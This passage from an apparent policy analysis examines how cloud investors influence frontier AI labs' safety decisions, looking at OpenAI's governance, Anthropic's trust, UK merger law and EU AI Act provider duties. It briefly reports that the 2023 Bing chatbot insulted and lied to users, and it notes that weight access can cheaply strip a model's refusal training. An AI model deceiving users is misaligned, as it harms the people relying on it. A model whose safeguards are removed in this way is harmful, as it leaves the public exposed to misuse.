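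Suppose the chief executive of the lab in the hospital case approved the release, but a parity clause let the cloud company delay it for weeks by being slow to put the model on its platform. The cloud company then had practical power over the release but no formal authority. If it never saw the test results, it also had no particular reason to use that power. One of its engineers, on loan to the lab, might have seen the results but had no power over the release.

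The table below shows the usual position of a cloud investor, though a contract can change any of the entries.

| Decision | Who usually has formal authority | How a cloud investor could hasten or delay it | What the investor may know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start or pause training | The lab's managers | Delivering chips or money early or late | How much compute the lab uses, but not necessarily what the model can do |
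| Test the model | The lab's managers and safety staff | Commercial deadlines that shorten testing, or extra compute for more of it | Results the lab shares, or that exchanged staff see |
| Secure the weights | The lab for its own systems; the cloud company for its data centres | Improving or neglecting its own security | Much about its data centres, less about the lab's staff |
| Release the model | The lab's chief executive or board | Parity clauses, payments tied to revenue, or a joint review board | Whatever its notice and consultation rights provide |
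| Restrict its use | Each company for the service it runs | Setting limits on its own service | Misuse by its own customers |
| Withdraw the model | Each company for the service it runs, subject to their contract | Removing the model from its platform, or continuing to run a licensed copy | Misuse by its own customers |
| Report an incident | Whichever company has a duty to report | Passing on evidence or holding it back | Its own records and customer complaints |

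Withdrawing a model can be harder than releasing it, because several companies may be running it by then. Lokmat Times relayed a 2023 Wall Street Journal report that a few teams at Microsoft had access to OpenAI's code and model weights. A company with its own copy could keep running a model after the lab stopped offering it, though the licence would determine whether it was allowed to.

### OpenAI's safety committee

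At OpenAI, an internal group of staff assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company.

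The committee's powers are unusually well documented because OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object to its October 2025 reorganisation. OpenAI's non-profit is incorporated in Delaware and operates and holds charitable assets in California. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a non-profit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

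The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI confirms that the committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. OpenAI also promised that a contract between the non-profit and the company would give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. Under the memorandum, OpenAI has to give that contract to the attorney general but doesn't have to publish it.

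On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not weigh shareholders' financial interests. If Microsoft complained that a delay would cost it a billion dollars in sales, the directors would have to ignore it. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that followed the reorganisation closely, called this rule a "critical foundational requirement". The memorandum expressly applies the rule to the board and the safety committee, but it is less clear whether Altman has to follow it when he approves a release as chief executive.

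The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's approval to change its mission, sell itself or, with some exceptions, create new shares with voting rights in board elections. This makes it difficult for an investor to negotiate a board seat. But both states' terms use the word "sole" only for the power to appoint directors, so they don't rule out other shareholders also having the power to remove them.

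The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and must receive the same information as the directors. This gives the committee good access to information as long as managers keep the board informed. If managers don't tell the directors about a bad test result, the chair has no guaranteed way of learning about it.

Delaware also required that, within a year, at least two directors, including Kolter, serve only on the Foundation's board. The second director is presumably Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026 and observes the company's board without a vote. Nearly all the other Foundation directors sit on both boards, and a law scholar told Fortune (2026) that they are "not really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023". The 2023 directors had full authority to dismiss Altman,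 but he returned within days of being dismissed.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted another critic, who called the non-profit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The challenge is fair, but a lack of public evidence doesn't settle it. The committee might have delayed a model without announcing it, or persuaded managers to run more tests before anyone had to vote. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker more modestly that outsiders can't easily judge how well such a company is governed because it has to publish so little.

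These terms don't give Microsoft a say in whether OpenAI releases a model, and they don't bind Microsoft. The committee oversees OpenAI and the companies OpenAI controls, which don't include Microsoft.

### The joint board and the Bing test in India

Microsoft had a formal role in OpenAI's safety decisions through the joint Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board. In a 2023 account of its safety practices, Microsoft said the two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release, or before either company put it into a product. Microsoft said they had used this process for several frontier models, including GPT-4.

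Unlike most of an investor's other contracts, this arrangement could give it knowledge of what a model can do and a say before the model's public release. It could also protect the lab from its investor, because Microsoft was building OpenAI's models into its own products.

In late 2022 Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* reports, citing a New Yorker investigation, that the test used GPT-4 before its public release and bypassed the joint board. OpenAI had reportedly advised against it. Fortune (2023) had already found signs that people in India encountered the Bing chatbot months before it became notorious elsewhere.

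In 2024 a Microsoft spokesman told the New York Times that the Indian test hadn't used any OpenAI model. The company later corrected this, saying that Bing had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4. It also said the safety board hadn't reviewed the tests beforehand but had approved them later. The correction makes the central claim much stronger than an anonymous allegation, though it doesn't cover how many people took part or whether the test harmed anyone.

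Before the wider launch in February 2023, OpenAI also reportedly warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into Bing. Soon after that launch, users found that the chatbot insulted them, lied and sulked (Business Today, 2023). Microsoft responded by limiting the chatbot's answers.

With Bing, Microsoft released the model itself, apparently against OpenAI's advice, whereas we might expect an investor to pressure the lab to release a model. Microsoft then restricted it. Microsoft can answer for both decisions because it made them, whatever influence it had over OpenAI.

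The episode also shows a weakness of joint boards. The board could review only what the companies brought to it, and Microsoft could start a test without the board's approval because it already had the model and the users. Approval after the test had begun couldn't protect the people who had already taken part. It isn't publicly clear what the penalty was, if any. The California memorandum doesn't mention the joint board, so it doesn't explain how the board's role fits with the safety committee's power to halt a release.

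### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic has no publicly known joint board of this kind, and its investors' formal rights are easier to describe because the company listed them in its October 2026 prospectus. Two special shares determine who chooses its board of directors.

Anthropic's seven co-founders hold, through a jointly owned company, a share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many other shares Anthropic issues. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes follow the split among public shareholders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share lapses once the joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

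The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the other special share, which lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. The founders' share decides the election of the remaining three. The trust has places for five trustees, who are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic. The four serving in October 2026 were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and a Harvard physicist.

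Amazon and Google cannot vote in any of these elections, because Anthropic gives their shares votes only where the law requires it. Delaware law mainly requires a vote on changes to the company's charter that would harm the rights of their class of shares in particular. Amazon could therefore vote on a proposal to take away its shares' right to dividends, but not on who sits on the board or on a shareholder proposal about safety testing.

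It is harder to establish who makes the final decision to release a model. The trust doesn't, because it has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to an Anthropic statement cited in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). It mainly chooses directors and gives advice. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. But Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for managers to defer to the board on a dangerous release.

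Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets out how the company tests more capable models and what safeguards they need. Under the version in force in 2025, the board approved changes to the policy after consulting the trust. Before releasing a model, the company also gave the trust its reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards. If that is still the procedure, Amazon and Google have no formal part in changing the policy. Amazon had a right to advise managers in 2024, but we don't know whether that right would cover a change to safety policy.

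### Whether anyone can overrule the trust

Critics have worried for years that the trust might lose its power if it used that power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trust could act against their wishes. If Amazon and Google had been among those shareholders, they would have had indirect power over most of the board.

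Later documents answer part of this criticism. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* examines the company's charter, which its author obtained from the State of Delaware, and finds that changing the trust's powers required a special voting threshold. This reassured the author only slightly. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, examines a newer charter in force shortly before the public share sale. Under that charter, turning the trust's special share into an ordinary one required the trust's own consent as well as large majorities of several classes of shareholders. loops concluded that any way for shareholders to dissolve the trust without its consent had to be in the trust agreement, which wasn't public.

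Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive a class of shares that votes only on certain limited matters. On this reading, the trust is still vulnerable, but to people inside the company rather than to its cloud investors. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The trustees' careers partly support that view, though trustees who aren't AI researchers can still choose directors who listen to researchers.

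Anthropic presents the trust as a way to hold directors accountable when a decision could have consequences far beyond the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trustees have no financial interest in the company so that they can weigh the public's interests alongside those of shareholders. In its prospectus, quoted by KSL, the company defends the possibility of changing the arrangement as a way to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". That is a reasonable aim for a structure meant to last decades, but it also means that the trust's independence depends on how hard the change would be and who has to agree to it.

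The trust may have more direct power than choosing directors. Days before the prospectus appeared, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust could block major decisions under terms Anthropic hadn't disclosed. The earlier charter required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model. loops suggests that the notice was meant to let the trust prevent a transfer it opposed by acting through its directors.

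In early October 2026, however, one of the trust's four board seats was empty. The three directors the trust had appointed made up only half of the six serving, and the chief executive could break a tie. Until the trust filled the seat, they couldn't win a vote against him without persuading at least one other director.

### Influence over sales and influence over safety

An investor can strongly influence a lab's commercial policy but have no influence over how it tests a model, or the reverse. A cloud company might dictate which companies a lab sells to and never see a safety report, while a minority investor with no say over prices or budgets might have the right to stop a dangerous release. Merger tests are designed to detect influence over commercial policy and could miss the minority investor's power over safety.

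In the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI, Microsoft's commercial influence and its role in reviewing models had different sources. The CMA traced the commercial influence mainly to money, compute and rights over technology, while the review role came from the joint safety board. Microsoft could have given up that role and kept all the commercial influence the CMA described.

For most partnerships, outsiders can't tell how much influence of either kind there is, because the published contracts and official findings leave out so much. The joint safety board's minutes and votes aren't public either. With few exceptions, only the companies and some authorities have the evidence needed to say firmly how a particular investor affected a particular safety decision.

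Suppose a lab needs four months to train a model and two months to test it. It has promised customers a release at the start of July, and its cloud investor is due to deliver the chips at the start of January. The chips arrive two months late, so training ends just as the release is due. The lab can release the model untested or make its customers wait until September. The investor has disrupted the lab's launch plans and budget, and if it delayed the chips on purpose to win a concession, a merger authority would have good evidence of influence. But although the investor created the pressure to skip the tests, the lab decides whether to skip them, and the investor may never learn what the lab decided.

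Suppose an investor has promised another $2 billion if the lab's revenue reaches $10 billion this year. In November the lab expects to fall $200 million short unless it releases its new model immediately, but its safety staff want six more weeks to test it. The investor's contract gives the lab a strong reason to go ahead, although the investor has no say in the release and may know nothing about the tests. If the payment depended instead on the model passing an independent safety test, the contract would give the lab a reason to wait. The investor's stake and votes would be the same in both versions, so an authority that looked only at those would see no difference.

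A joint board that can block a release gives an investor formal authority over one safety decision, and probably access to the test results. It doesn't let the investor set the lab's prices or choose its chief executive. The CMA might still count such a veto towards material influence, because releasing a major model is also a commercial decision. An investor whose own product competes with the new model could raise a safety objection to protect its sales, and outsiders would need the board's records to tell that from honest caution.

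In the hospital case, those records could matter more than anything in a merger file. They might show that the cloud company's representatives voted to release the model after reading a report warning that it could write destructive software. That would be direct evidence that the company took part in the decision, so nobody would have to infer its influence from its one-fifth stake.

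## Where the merger tests fail for compute-for-equity deals

A merger authority can order companies to hand over internal documents, and its staff are used to judging how much one company can influence another. Starting from its findings could save a lot of work for anyone trying to determine who shares responsibility for a lab's model.

### The argument from influence to accountability

On this view, those who have the power to prevent harm should be responsible for it. If a company could easily have stopped a dangerous release but didn't, it seems unfair for victims who couldn't have stopped it to bear the whole loss. Holding the company responsible also gives other companies a reason to act before anyone gets hurt.

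The idea that any company able to stop a model should answer for its risks covers too many companies. The electricity company that supplies a data centre could stop a model by cutting off the power, but hardly anyone would blame it for what the model does. It has no part in the lab's plans and no reason to know about them. The idea is more convincing if it applies only to companies that can affect how the lab makes its decisions.

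Merger authorities look for roughly this kind of investor, one that influences a company without owning it. The CMA found Microsoft's influence over OpenAI by looking at money, compute and licences. A share register would have revealed almost nothing about that influence, because it lists owners and their votes. The CMA's test would also exclude a lab's electricity supplier, because economic dependence alone doesn't amount to material influence.

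An investor found to have material influence over a lab should therefore bear some accountability for safety. This proposal is most plausible when the investor's duties are light. The investor might only have to ask for the safety test results before each major release and tell a regulator if the lab refused to provide them. It wouldn't have to pay for every harm the model causes. A company that already advises the lab's managers on strategy could do this with little extra work.

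However, the argument starts from the power to prevent harm and ends with a test of power over what a lab does in the marketplace. It works only if companies with one of these powers usually have the other.

### What a safety regulator could borrow

Some of the CMA's methods would be useful even to a regulator that rejected the argument. The CMA gives the commercial reality of a partnership more weight than its legal form, and a safety regulator could do the same. An investor whose staff join the lab's launch meetings every week may matter more than one that has never used its written right to be consulted.

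A safety regulator could also adapt the CMA's dependency test by asking whether a supplier could use the lab's dependence to shorten model testing, or to bring forward or delay a release.

The cost of switching suppliers is one sign of dependence. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than comparable compute under its long-term contracts. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that this helped turn a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss of $567 million. A lab can find other chips quickly, but its main suppliers know how expensive that would be.

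The power to demand documents is probably the most valuable thing to copy from merger control. The CMA used formal notices under section 109 of the Enterprise Act to question Microsoft and OpenAI. Its decision cites a strategy document that Microsoft's senior managers prepared in August 2023 and a message between OpenAI executives from August 2024. Companies don't put such documents in public filings, and the filings have other gaps. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, a cloud provider, but Cape Fear Advisors did not find Akamai's name in Anthropic's prospectus.

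### Cloud A and Cloud B

Suppose Cloud A owns 14% of a lab and supplies 60% of its compute. Cloud B owns 12% and supplies 30%, and smaller companies supply the rest. Neither investor has voting shares or a board seat, but Cloud A has a right to consult the lab's managers on important business matters. Cloud A bought its shares three years ago, when the lab had few UK customers and got only a fifth of its compute from Cloud A.

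Cloud A has promised to invest another $3 billion if the lab's revenue for the year reaches a target. In September the lab is behind. Its chief executive brings forward the launch of a new model and cuts its testing from ten weeks to four. One of the dropped tests would have checked whether the model can convincingly imitate bank staff on the phone. The lab reaches its target and Cloud A pays. Early the next year, fraudsters use the model to steal from 20,000 people.

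Cloud A knew about the new launch date but not about the missing tests. Cloud B learned of the date when the lab announced it publicly.

### Commercial policy and safety testing

The CMA might well find that Cloud A could influence the lab's commercial policy, for example by discouraging it from buying another company's chips. But the CMA would reach the same finding if the lab had run all ten weeks of tests, so the finding wouldn't show whether Cloud A had anything to do with the cut in testing.

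A defender of the proposal can reply that launching a model is a commercial decision, and that the lab cut its tests for commercial reasons. This is a good reply about launch dates, because an investor that can move a launch date can often affect how much testing the lab does. But the CMA can find material influence without looking at launch dates. If its evidence concerned only the lab's choice of chips, we would still have to find out whether Cloud A could affect the launch.

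Relying on a merger finding can also give an investor a duty it can't perform. For example, an investor might have great influence over a lab's prices but no access to its test results. A regulator could avoid both this mistake and its opposite by asking directly whether the investor influences the lab's safety decisions. But that would require separate evidence and a separate test, so starting from a merger finding would save the regulator much less work.

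### Influence that began too long ago

Cloud A bought its shares three years ago. If it gained material influence then, the CMA's four-month limit has long passed. Since then Cloud A's share of the lab's compute has tripled, but gaining more influence within the same level of control doesn't create a new merger situation. If Cloud A instead gained material influence gradually, as the lab came to need more of its chips, the CMA would have to decide when that happened.

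The CMA can still record influence that it has no power to review, as it did with Microsoft's influence since 2019. A safety regulator may not be able to rely on such findings, because Microsoft acknowledged its influence when doing so had few consequences. If acknowledging influence brought safety duties, a company would have a strong reason to contest the finding. The CMA might then spend months proving influence that it had no power to act on.

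Parliament could remove the time limit for safety purposes. The limit exists so that companies don't have to fear an authority undoing their merger years after they have combined their businesses. That reason doesn't apply to a duty to ask about safety tests, which wouldn't undo a merger. Removing the limit would solve the problem, but only by giving the authority a power that merger law doesn't now contain.

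### Thresholds based on sales

In its 2024 review of Amazon's partnership with Anthropic, the CMA never decided whether Amazon had material influence, because the deal didn't meet the size condition. Stopping there made sense in a competition review, since a company with few sales usually has little effect on a market.

The turnover threshold has some relation to risk, because sales roughly indicate how many people use a model. But a lab's most dangerous model may be one it hasn't begun to sell, and turnover doesn't reflect the risk that someone will steal the weights. A lab could train a dangerous model with one investor's chips and money while making almost no sales in the UK.

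The threshold and the time limit can together keep a company permanently outside merger review. If the CMA had looked at Cloud A's investment when it was made, it would probably have gone no further because the lab had few UK customers. By the time the lab had enough sales to meet the threshold, the time limit for reviewing Cloud A's influence would have passed.

### Terms that change during a review

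Suppose the CMA opens a review of Cloud A in January, after the launch. In March, Cloud A gives up its right to be consulted and agrees to let the lab buy all its new capacity elsewhere. In September, the CMA concludes that Cloud A has no material influence. That may be correct by then, but the lab cut its tests a year earlier, before Cloud A made these concessions.

Someone deciding who should answer for the fraud could avoid this problem by using documents from the time of the safety decision to assess how much influence the investor had then. Courts often reconstruct past events like this, and the companies can't change their old emails by signing a new contract. A merger authority has less reason to do this work because it has to decide whether to intervene now.

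### Two suppliers and one lab

Cloud B would have to triple its deliveries to the lab to replace Cloud A, and Cloud A would have to increase its deliveries by 50% to replace Cloud B. Chips are so scarce that probably neither could do this quickly, so the lab can't easily manage without either. Yet the CMA might find that neither cloud has material influence over the lab, partly because the lab has two large suppliers.

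The Enterprise Act allows the CMA to treat companies as one if they act together to secure or exercise control. That would help if Cloud A and Cloud B had agreed on what they wanted from the lab, but they are competitors and may never have discussed it. Each earns more when the lab sells more, and the lab's managers can work that out without being told.

Under the proposal, if both investors fall just short of material influence, neither has a safety duty, although together they supply 90% of the lab's compute. If both have material influence, both must ask about the tests, and each may assume the other is doing it properly. An authority that assesses one relationship at a time can't divide the work between them.

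### Clouds that depend on their labs

A supplier can also depend on the lab. A cloud company's backlog is the total value of signed contracts for cloud computing it hasn't yet delivered (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). Telecom Live's *Two of the biggest cash-burning AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI* reports that The Information found contracts with Anthropic and OpenAI made up roughly half of a $2 trillion backlog across the leading US cloud companies.

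The figures for individual companies are less complete. Google's backlog roughly doubled in the first three months of 2026, to more than $460 billion, and a new deal with Anthropic accounted for much of the increase, according to the same outlet, quoted by Parekh in *Anthropic & OpemAI > half of $2 trillion in Cloud Co backlogs*. Amazon's backlog was $364 billion at the end of that quarter. Amazon's dependence on the two labs has probably grown since then, because it didn't announce Anthropic's promise to spend more than $100 billion until April.

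Oracle, another cloud company, had a backlog of $664 billion by September, as Moadel (2026) reports in *Oracle Surges 7% as AI Cloud Backlog Hits $664B*. AIStockWire counts about $300 billion of contracts between Oracle and OpenAI. If Oracle has delivered little under those contracts so far, OpenAI accounts for about 45% of its backlog. This estimate is rough because AIStockWire counts contracts at face value and Oracle may count them differently.

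A cloud company would find it hard to replace OpenAI or Anthropic with another customer of the same size. AIStockWire attributes $730.4 billion of signed compute contracts to OpenAI, $671.5 billion to Anthropic, and $70.9 billion to Microsoft, the next largest buyer. While chips are scarce, a cloud company could still sell the capacity to many smaller customers, but it would have to find them and might have to accept lower prices.

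The labs can't easily leave either. AIStockWire lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable. But Sean notes that Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft fall due only as those companies deliver the capacity, so a supplier that withheld chips would also delay its own income.

Suppose the lab accounts for 40% of Cloud A's backlog. If Cloud A threatened to cut off the lab's chips, the lab's managers might reasonably doubt the threat. An authority that looked only at the lab's reliance on Cloud A for 60% of its compute would overestimate Cloud A's influence. The CMA can take the lab's bargaining power into account because it examines the whole relationship.

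Merger tests are less useful for predicting what Cloud A would want. If the lab stopped selling its best model for six months, shareholders might wonder whether it could still pay for all the compute it had ordered, and Cloud A's share price could fall. Cloud A might therefore have the power to slow the lab down and a strong reason not to use it. Supporters of a legal duty on investors can fairly say that the duty would be most useful in this situation, because Cloud A's own interests won't lead it to ask difficult questions. But the same conflict makes a finding of influence poor evidence that an investor would use its influence to make a model safer.

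### Stakes that can grow or gain votes

The size of a stake and its votes can both change. The agreement for Google's $10 billion share purchase in November 2026 set an ownership threshold. If the full purchase would have taken Google above it, Google would have received fewer shares and put the rest of the money into a note, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Anthropic would have received the same money, but Google's shareholding would have looked smaller. The value of such notes can also be unclear. Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion.

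Non-voting shares can also become voting shares when someone else buys them, as Anthropic's generally do if the buyer is unaffiliated. If the lab in the example had the same rule, Cloud A couldn't vote its 14%, but it could choose who got a 14% voting stake. That power would matter most at a lab whose other shares were spread among many holders. It matters less at Anthropic because of the founders' special share.

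UK law ignores an option until its holder exercises it. This is reasonable, because the holder may never do so, and if conversion gives an investor a higher level of control, the CMA can review it then. But the lab's managers may already treat Cloud A carefully because they expect it to become a larger shareholder, or to choose who becomes one, in a few years. A regulator would need internal documents to tell whether this expectation affected a decision, since a convertible note alone proves very little.

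### Slight influence and near-total influence

Material influence ranges from slight influence to almost complete control. Cloud A might be near the bottom of this range, while the CMA placed Microsoft near the top. If safety duties depended only on a finding of material influence, both companies would have the same duties.

An authority could state the degree of influence in its decision, as the CMA did when it called Microsoft's influence "high". But the CMA has no scale for this and doesn't need one, since its powers are the same anywhere within a level. If a company's legal duties depended on whether its influence was "considerable" or "high", it could easily dispute which term applied.

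Basing duties on specific powers would be easier. An authority can establish whether an investor has a right to see test results or veto a launch without deciding how influential the investor is overall.

### Findings that go out of date

The CMA found in November 2024 that Google had no material influence over Anthropic, but the CMA was assessing a much smaller business that relied less on cloud companies' marketplaces. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times its revenue a year earlier, according to Rijo. The marketplaces brought in 11% of its revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. The share was 44% in the first nine months of 2026, EconoTimes reports.

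Some of the changes make Anthropic more independent. Anthropic announced that its public share sale closed on 20 November 2026, with investors buying 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. That comes to about $93.5 billion. Some of the shares may have come from existing holders, but Anthropic now has a large source of money besides its cloud investors. Its compute commitments have also grown enormously. We can't tell from the decision whether Google has more or less influence now than in 2024.

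The CMA's decision on Microsoft also became outdated quickly. In March 2025 the CMA gave weight to OpenAI's falling reliance on Microsoft for compute. Seven months later OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Microsoft's cloud. The CMA may still have been right, since OpenAI was also signing huge contracts with other suppliers, but a regulator could no longer safely rely on its March account of the relationship.

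The CMA's merger powers don't provide for renewing its findings every year. Banks and insurers are used to regular supervision of this kind, and it would suit a relationship that changes with each contract.

### The example under four countries' rules

The table applies the UK, EU, German and US tests to the two investors, assuming that they don't act together and that no unpublished contract gives either a veto.

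| Test | Cloud A | Cloud B | What decides the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: material influence | Possible, but probably too old to review | Unlikely | Whether the lab's dependence lets the investor influence its commercial policy |
| EU: decisive influence | No | No | Whether the investor can determine or block strategic decisions |
| Germany: competitively significant influence | Probably not | Probably not | Whether the influence rests on shares or other company-law rights |
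| US: Clayton Act section 7 | Authorities can challenge the stake | Authorities can challenge the stake | Whether the purchase may substantially lessen competition |
| US: advance notification | Not for non-voting shares | Not for non-voting shares | Whether the investor acquires voting shares above a set value |

Under the proposal, Cloud A might have a safety duty in the UK but not in Germany, although people in both countries use the same model and face the same risk. The US authorities could challenge both stakes without deciding whether either investor had any influence. None of the results would change if the lab had kept the test it dropped.

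### Who could have prevented the fraud

The lab could have prevented the fraud most directly. Its chief executive knew that the model had been tested for only four weeks and could have postponed the launch. A delay might have cost the lab $3 billion of investment, which is a strong reason to hurry, but the decision was still the lab's.

Cloud A could have removed much of the pressure by giving the lab another three months to reach its target. It would have paid the same $3 billion a little later. It didn't know the lab had cut the tests, but it knew the lab had moved up the launch, and it had a right to ask why. It could also have foreseen the problem when it wrote the contract. A term extending the deadline whenever the lab postponed a launch for safety tests would have helped, although Cloud A would have needed a way to check that the lab wasn't just using the tests as an excuse.

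Cloud A supplied most of the lab's compute and could have taken the more drastic step of refusing to run the new model. But this would probably have broken its contract, and Cloud A had no evidence that the model was dangerous. It would be unreasonable to expect a supplier to shut down its largest customer on a vague suspicion.

Cloud B could have done less to prevent the fraud. If it sold the lab's models to its own customers, it could have asked for test results before listing the new one. That might have kept the model from some of the fraudsters, but not from those who bought it directly from the lab. Cloud B could also have offered the lab $3 billion to replace Cloud A's money, but it had no reason to think the lab needed it.

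Of the two investors, Cloud A had the better chance to prevent the fraud. This agrees with the UK result, but largely by coincidence. If Cloud B had promised the $3 billion instead, and everything else had stayed the same, Cloud B would have been the one able to relieve the pressure by changing a date. The CMA would probably still have regarded Cloud A as more influential, because Cloud A would still have supplied twice as much compute and had the right to be consulted. A regulator that relied on the merger finding would then have questioned the wrong investor.

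### What investors would give up to avoid a duty

Even if the tests worked perfectly, investors might respond by changing their contracts. If a finding of material influence brought a duty to answer for safety, Cloud A's lawyers would look for ways to reduce its influence. They would start with the rights that bring in no money, such as the right to be consulted, to have a board observer, or to sit on a joint committee that reviews new models. Cloud A would be more reluctant to give up its compute contract or its shares.

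After these changes, Cloud A would still profit from early launches and its next payment would still depend on revenue, so the pressure to launch early would remain. But the duty would have removed a possible source of caution, because Cloud A would no longer hear about launch plans in advance or have a formal chance to question them.

There is only a little evidence that investors behave like this. Microsoft gained the right to appoint an observer to OpenAI's board in the month the CMA opened its investigation, and gave up that right seven months later. Giving it up helped Microsoft's case, because the CMA counted this among the signs that Microsoft's influence had limits. But the published decision doesn't give Microsoft's reason, and one example wouldn't establish a pattern even if it did.

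The CMA's emphasis on substance makes this kind of avoidance harder. Cloud A couldn't escape a finding just by dropping its right to be consulted if the lab still depended on its chips and money. An investor that has put billions of dollars into a company also has its own reasons to stay informed. But it is likely to care more about revenue forecasts than safety tests. And in a close case, one extra right could decide whether the investor has material influence, so investors near the threshold would have the strongest incentive to drop it.

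Parliament could reduce that incentive by leaving safety rights out of the assessment. The CMA already gives almost no weight to the ordinary rights that protect an investor's money. It could treat a right to see test results, or to delay a launch on safety grounds, the same way. An investor could then keep these rights without increasing its legal exposure. But a right to delay a launch is also commercially valuable, particularly to an investor with a competing product. The CMA would have to check how the investor used the right, and the lab and the investor would need to keep records of their reasons.

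## Whom AI safety laws hold responsible for a frontier model

A legislature can make a company responsible for a model's safety without measuring anyone's influence, by placing duties directly on the company that trains the model or the one that sells it. Lawmakers in the EU, California and New York have mostly done this. Their laws place nearly all the duties on the lab, and a cloud investor has duties only if it also does something else, such as selling a product built on the model.

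### The provider in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider". A company is the provider if it develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for the model.

The EU AI Act requires every provider to document its model and give certain information to companies that build products on it. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a systemic risk, meaning one that could affect the EU as a whole. Frontier models are well above this level. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, protect them from theft, reduce their risks and report serious incidents.

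Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require the provider to restrict or withdraw the model, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act directs the demands for documents to the provider, and the Commission has no power under these rules to question a company that only invested in the provider, unlike the CMA, which could question both Microsoft and OpenAI about their partnership.

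The definition of a provider doesn't mention shares, votes or influence. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that has another company develop a model for it and then puts the model on the market is the provider. So is a lab that uploads its model to a repository hosted by another company. The guidelines aren't binding, but they will guide enforcement, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

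### When a cloud investor could be the provider

Suppose the cloud company in the hospital case funded the lab, rented it chips and sold access to the model under the lab's name. The cloud company would not be the provider, because the lab developed the model for itself and put it on the market.

Rebranding the model probably wouldn't change this. If the lab already sells the model in the EU and the cloud company offers it under a new name, the lab is still the company that developed it. Under the Act's stricter rule for high-risk AI systems, a company that puts its name on somebody else's system becomes its provider. The Act has no equivalent rule for general-purpose models.

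The cloud company would be the provider if it commissioned the model, for example by paying the lab to train a medical model to its specifications and then selling that model only under its own name. The cloud company would then have to test the model, even if it owned no part of the lab. The provider is harder to identify when an investor pays for a training run and receives an exclusive licence to the resulting model. A regulator would need to find out who decided what the model should do and who first offered it to customers, which it couldn't determine from the size of the investor's stake.

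A company can also become a provider by modifying a model. In *General-purpose AI models*, the law firm CMS explains that the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, this requires more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the lab trained its model with 3 × 10²⁶ calculations, the cloud company would have to use more than 10²⁶ on its modification to become a provider. Adapting the model to answer questions about hospital records would normally take a tiny fraction of that. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers will become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

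The amount of compute used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much the modification affects safety. A company with access to a model's weights can, at very little cost, undo much of the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. The compute-based rule of thumb would not cover this, though the Commission could still argue that the modification had significantly changed the model's risk.

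Responsibility can also depend on where the lab offers the model. If a lab supplies a model outside the EU and another company builds it into a product sold in the EU, the lab is normally the provider. But if the lab has explicitly excluded use in the EU, the other company becomes the provider, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. A cloud company could therefore owe all of a provider's duties for a model it did not help train.

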